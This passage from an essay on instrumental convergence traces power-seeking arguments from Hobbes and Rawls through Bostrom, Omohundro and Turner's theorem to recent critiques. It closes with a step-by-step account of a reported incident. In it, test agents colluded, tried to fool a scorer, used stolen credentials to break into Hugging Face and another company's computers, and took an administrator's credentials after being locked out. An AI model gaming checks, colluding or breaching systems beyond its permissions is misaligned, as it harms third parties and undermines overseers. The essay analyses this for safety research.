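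The plan works by keeping the machine from reaching beyond its own computers, and if Drexler's methods succeed, they also keep it from having a long-range goal. The plan would be much weaker if engineers merely locked in a machine whose overriding goal was already to find a proof. That machine would have the same reason to escape as to acquire more computers, since both would improve its chances of finding one.

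Present AI systems already work on open problems in sessions that people start and can end. In the August attempt, Claude, unlike the machine in the story, doubted that it could make progress. It tried 650 ideas without success, and the employee had to keep urging it on with messages such as "believe in yourself". It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Claude made this large effort because somebody asked, so it is poor evidence about how a machine whose only goal was to prove a theorem would behave.

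Drexler sees difficulties with his own plan. It can be hard to tell what a very intelligent system might infer from a little information, and some problems include facts about the outside world. Narrow specialists are also of limited use separately, so people will want to combine them, and he warns that they could build a risky system from safe components. He expects very strong pressure to put superintelligent systems to work. A theorem prover that knows only mathematics may be safe, but its owners will sooner or later want to connect it to something that knows about computers, money and electricity.

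## From single examples to a claim about almost any goal

The machine in the Riemann hypothesis example takes computers because they help it find proofs. A reader who accepts this could still think that a machine with a different job would use only what its owners gave it. Adding examples about chess, bottles and an encyclopedia brings the number of goals to four, but nobody could check all the others one at a time. A claim about almost any goal needs a reason for taking resources that doesn't depend on what the goal is.

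The simplest reason of this kind concerns options. Let *S* be everything a machine could bring about with its present means, and let *T* be everything it could bring about with more. If the extra means cost nothing and the machine can leave them idle, then *T* contains all of *S*. Let *u*(*x*) measure how well a result *x* serves the machine's goal. Then

highest *u*(*x*) in *T* ≥ highest *u*(*x*) in *S*.

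This is true for every possible *u*, whether the machine counts proofs, bottles or grains of sand. The same reasoning applies to staying switched on. A running machine can nearly always do nothing and let events go as they would if it were off, so staying on keeps that outcome possible and adds others.

The result is general because it is weak. The two sides may be equal, in which case the machine gains nothing from the extra means. Acquiring extra means also usually takes resources. Finally, *u* depends only on outcomes, whereas a goal could also cover how the machine achieves them. For example, a machine whose goal is to prove a theorem on its assigned computers gets no credit for a proof found on stolen ones. Most of the later debate is about how much these limitations matter.

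### The same reason in Hobbes and Rawls

Philosophers applied this reasoning to people long before anyone applied it to machines. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent good". The definition does not specify the good, so power is useful to both a miser and a missionary. Hobbes counted riches, reputation and friends as power, and noted that people use them to get more of it.

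He then attributed to all mankind a restless desire of "power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought this came from insecurity as well as greed, because even a man satisfied with moderate power can't be sure of keeping it unless he acquires more.

Unlike the argument about options, Hobbes's argument gives a person with small ambitions a reason to keep gathering resources, but it applies only when there are rivals. A castaway with a full larder has no need to gather more, while the Riemann machine could use more computers even if it were alone on the planet. A machine with a small task would have Hobbes's reason to gather more than the task requires if it were among people who might switch it off.

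In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it, their talents, or what they would want out of life. He argued that a rational person wants certain "primary goods" whatever else he wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the basis for self-respect. People could therefore try to secure a good share of these before knowing what they would use them for. Anyone predicting the behavior of a machine without knowing its goal is in much the same position.

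Rawls admitted that some people, perhaps for religious reasons, would not want more wealth, but he replied that nobody would force them to accept it. This is like assuming that a machine can leave its extra computers idle. In 1973 another American philosopher, Thomas Nagel, objected that primary goods don't serve all ideas of a good life equally well. He argued that they help most with individual plans and less with a life that requires a particular kind of society, so becoming rich wouldn't help someone who wants to live in a village where nobody is rich.

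Hobbes and Rawls only had to consider people. People everywhere need food and can be hurt, so they might agree about the value of money and safety because they have similar bodies. Bostrom's hypothetical machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay does not share human biology. To extend the argument to machines, somebody had to state it without relying on human nature.

### How the reason reached machines

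In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagines a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Dexters favor the right and Sinisters the left. Both want to minimise traffic accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A subgoal thus depends on both a goal and a belief about how to achieve it, so people with the same goal can have opposite subgoals.

In the reverse case, convergence, machines with different goals face many of the same facts, such as that a machine can do nothing while it is off, and these facts can lead them to the same subgoal. Yudkowsky took this step too when he called certain subgoals convergent across many final goals. The passage is in a section of about six pages in a text of some 280. Other sections are titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait" and "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity". He had thus rejected the usual reasons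 for expecting machines to turn on people, and had a different one that did not require a machine to resemble a person.

Bostrom introduced the paperclip machine in a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a superintelligent machine could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Burden et al. explain that the machine would also have a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

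The paperclip example is easier to generalize than the Riemann hypothesis example. A famous unsolved problem might seem to require enormous computers, but nobody would blame the disaster on something special about paperclips, so readers can easily substitute stamps or spoons. These substitutions still keep the words "as many as possible". The example therefore suggests that different open-ended goals lead to similar behavior, but it provides much less evidence about goals that a machine can finish.

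Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of a 2008 conference, replaced the example with an argument. He used the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. In this theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In outline, the argument has four steps.

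1. The machine judges every action by its present utility function *u*. The actions include changes to the machine itself, such as faster hardware or a new goal.
2. For almost any *u*, a future with a capable machine working towards *u* is better than one without.
3. Everything a machine does, including thinking, takes space, time, matter and energy.
4. For almost any *u*, the machine therefore has reason to keep running, keep its goal, improve itself and gather resources.

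None of these steps requires hunger, fear or ambition. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them.

The argument assumes that the machine maximises expected utility. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would change itself to do so, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Burden et al. are less sure that intelligence requires maximising expected utility, since humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, often make choices out of anger or sadness. The philosopher Christian Tarsney adopts the assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but he too is sceptical of arguments that all sufficiently optimised agents must satisfy it.

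Bostrom's 2012 paper added the division into two theses and the exceptions to each subgoal, but later writers sometimes leave out his qualifications. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents convergence as a result about capable agents "whatever their terminal goal", just before quoting Bostrom's sentence, which covers only "a wide range of final goals".

### Documented influence and mere resemblance

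The best documented influence is Omohundro's on Bostrom, who discussed Omohundro's paper by name. Good's influence is also easy to trace. Vinge discussed his work in 1993, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues credited him with the idea of self-improving machines. But the idea they took from him was the intelligence explosion, which is part 3 of the later argument, and not a general claim about subgoals, which Good did not make.

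Wiener's influence shows most clearly in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose we really desire. Russell draws on Wiener for the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose. His well-known joke that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead illustrates the newer convergence argument, which holds that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on.

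Minsky's influence is harder to trace. Drexler says that a remark by Minsky about chess helped shape Drexler's own concerns. That is a real influence, though the only evidence for it is Drexler's memory. Russell and Norvig discuss Minsky's theorem-prover alongside Omohundro's chess program, but they did so after Omohundro's paper was published, so the pairing shows only that they noticed a resemblance, not that Omohundro learned from Minsky. Both Minsky and Omohundro used a chess machine as an example, but chess had been a favorite example in AI for decades.

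Even people looking for precursors didn't agree on who they were. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, omits Wiener and includes Minsky's afterword only as a cross-reference under a story about robots that carry out their orders too literally. Muehlhauser thought this sort of history could help show how often people reach the same conclusion independently, which may be what happened here.

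The current debate mostly ignores the early writers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the whole line of argument. The oldest work on AI in his reference list dates from 2008, and the list includes nothing by Hobbes or Rawls.

### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to make the claim about "almost any goal" precise enough to prove. In Thorstad's simplified account of their model, the world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent moves to a state and receives the reward attached to it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The rewards represent the agent's goal. To find out whether something holds for most goals, one shuffles the rewards among the states and counts how many of the resulting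 arrangements it holds for.

Suppose a machine is about to make its first move. It can enter Off, where it stays forever, or room A, where it can stay or go on to room B. The rewards for being in these three states are 1, 2 and 3 per step, in any order, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Reward in Off | Reward in A | Reward in B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Enter Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Enter Off |
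| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter A and stay |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go through A to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter A and stay |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go through A to B |

Four of the six goals favor staying on. The closest case is the fourth row, where the machine gets a reward of 1 in room A before it reaches the 3 in room B. With γ = 0.9, this plan is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 per step, which beats the 2 from Off. If γ were below 0.5, Off would be worth more in this row, and the goals would split three to three.

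The theorem allows for such ties. Room A gives the machine a copy of its only option at Off, which is to stay in one place forever, and also leads to B. Suppose one move leads to a copy of all of another move's options in this way, and the machine can't reach either set of states by a different first move. Then, for every γ, at least as many shufflings favor the move with more options as favor the other.

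Turner and his colleagues also defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there now. In the example, Off has a power of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. Room A has a power of about 2.67, because the machine can choose the better of two rooms. Power here means being well placed to get a reward before anyone knows where the reward will be, which is close to Hobbes's definition.

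The count becomes more lopsided in larger worlds. If a very patient machine could move freely among 99 rooms or enter Off, only one in a hundred shufflings of the rewards would put the highest reward in Off.

The proof doesn't show that a machine would fight its owners. It assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, that its goal is a sum of rewards over time, and that being off is a single state the agent can't leave. Stopping someone who is reaching for the switch might be difficult or leave the agent worse off, unlike entering a room. Turner and his colleagues wrote that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They further conjectured that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

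Giving Off a higher reward to solve this problem can make the machine switch itself off on its first move and do no work, as in the first two rows of the table. Burden et al. describe a similar result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a machine with a shutdown button. The machine resists if it values shutdown too little, but if it values shutdown too much, it has a reason to make people press the button, perhaps by alarming them. If the value is chosen to make the machine indifferent, it may take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

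### What the count leaves out

In his neatest objection, Thorstad replaces Off with Dreamland, a set of connected states that the machine can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the example now has twelve. The highest reward would fall in Dreamland in ten of every twelve shufflings, or 83%, so a very patient machine would go there under most goals.

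If this is a serious prediction, engineers could easily prevent the problem by telling their machines about Dreamland. A defender would probably answer that an intelligent machine would treat ten kinds of sheep-counting as little different from being off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it abandons the method of counting states. The objection seems right about the theorem, because the number of states depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, and a fact about machines shouldn't depend on that.

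Thorstad also argues that shuffling a machine's rewards among outcomes tells us little about the goal it has. If Off has the highest reward, the machine enters Off, even though most other arrangements of the rewards would have led it elsewhere. He compares this to a man who could help an old lady across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Each crime added to the man's options increases the share of shuffled values that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

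How much the comparison reassures us depends on how well engineers can train a machine. Tarsney uses random goals to represent our ignorance of which goals a machine will have. If power is useful for most goals, machines tend by default to pursue it, and engineers can't be very confident that they have trained this tendency out of a machine before deploying it. Tarsney says this lack of confidence rests on the claims that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals (the orthogonality thesis) and that giving a machine the right goals is hard, or at least hard to confirm in advance. He doesn't know whether giving a machine the right goals will turn out to be hard. The argument for catastrophe requires a separate premise, that a machine with superhuman abilities would endanger humanity if it valued power as a means.

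Thorstad expects language models to do fairly well, because they understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was superintelligent and its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise an atrocity described to it, but weaker evidence about what a model would do during days of unsupervised work, when no one asks the question.

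Thorstad argues that even if power is useful for nearly every goal, it doesn't follow that machines would seize it. Bostrom's sentence moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that machines would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The inequality about options supports only the claim that power is useful. The stronger claims also require assuming that the machine cares too little about people to take their losses into account, as in the Riemann example.

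Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, questions how much is useful to nearly every goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he considers an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include resources. These biases only make such choices more likely. Thorstad reports that Gallow also says getting rid of people might reduce a machine's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

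Tarsney defends a more modest thesis in reply. He, too, gives an agent a random utility function, with no outcome more likely than any other to be its favorite, and has it make choices in a tree of decisions and chance events. He defines power in several ways and finds that each kind is convergent to some degree. But he proves that no definition ranks every pair of options. Suppose a machine can have either a laboratory or a fleet of ships. Neither lets it do everything the other does, so we can't say which it would choose until we know whether its goal is to make drugs or move cargo.

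The difficulty shrinks as the power an agent could gain approaches absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that a laboratory or a fleet could give it. By the inequality about options, no goal concerned only with outcomes would rank anything above having that power. Tarsney therefore thinks the convergence thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A machine would still have to weigh the risk of failing, and that risk is very large for present systems, so the thesis is least informative about the machines that researchers can test.

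### Why AI agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers, two from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. They published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

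In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues give enough detail to reconstruct how a test question led to the attack.

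1. An agent with an impossible task looked for another way to get a passing score.
2. Agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag without using the flaw.
3. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.
4. They thought Hugging Face might hold data from other runs of the test, with clues about the scorer.
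5. To get in, they used login credentials they had found on the internet and ran commands from another company's cloud computer, which they had also broken into.

The belief in step 3 was false. According to the researchers, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Like the Sinisters on Yudkowsky's planet, the agents got their subgoal from a goal and a belief, and that false belief was enough to make hundreds of them enter another company's computers.

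The researchers had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Orders from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
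| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figures are rough because the researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. One researcher half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Still, the agents' own words often support the labels.

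This is strong evidence for part 4 of the later argument, that a machine may take resources as a means to its goal. Nobody had told the agents to collect credentials, and most agents in the sample seem to have wanted them for what the credentials would let them do. Some agents also tried to increase the group's general capabilities without a clear use in mind.

The evidence for part 6, the claim about almost any goal, is much weaker. The agents had different tasks, but nearly all of them shared the goal of passing the same kind of test with the same imagined scorer, so their similar behavior doesn't show that agents with other goals would act the same way. A better test would give agents unrelated goals and see whether they still sought the same things. The agents also ran on a few models from one company, and the researchers did not investigate how training had produced the behavior. If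 training had rewarded breaking into systems often enough, the agents might have done it from habit rather than as a means to their goals.

The evidence on self-preservation points the other way. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their own tasks, because other agents would learn from the results. One still had a very large budget left but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, and concluded "Sacrifice rational." An urge to survive would have made this difficult. The choice makes more sense if staying in operation mattered only as a means to a goal, although that goal must then have included the success of other agents, which nobody had assigned. Another agent set a trap to report on the scorer, estimated that the trap was more likely to spoil its own task than to help, and deleted it minutes before submitting.

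The case also bears on Thorstad's hope that moral understanding will restrain language models. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account because it considered this social engineering. Like Thorstad outside the bank, these two agents had concerns that counted against a useful action, but for most of the others such concerns weren't strong enough to stop them.

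Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Mother Jones reports. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one treated the error as a sign of a busy server and waited. Others went back to attacking OpenAI's software store and obtained an administrator's credentials.
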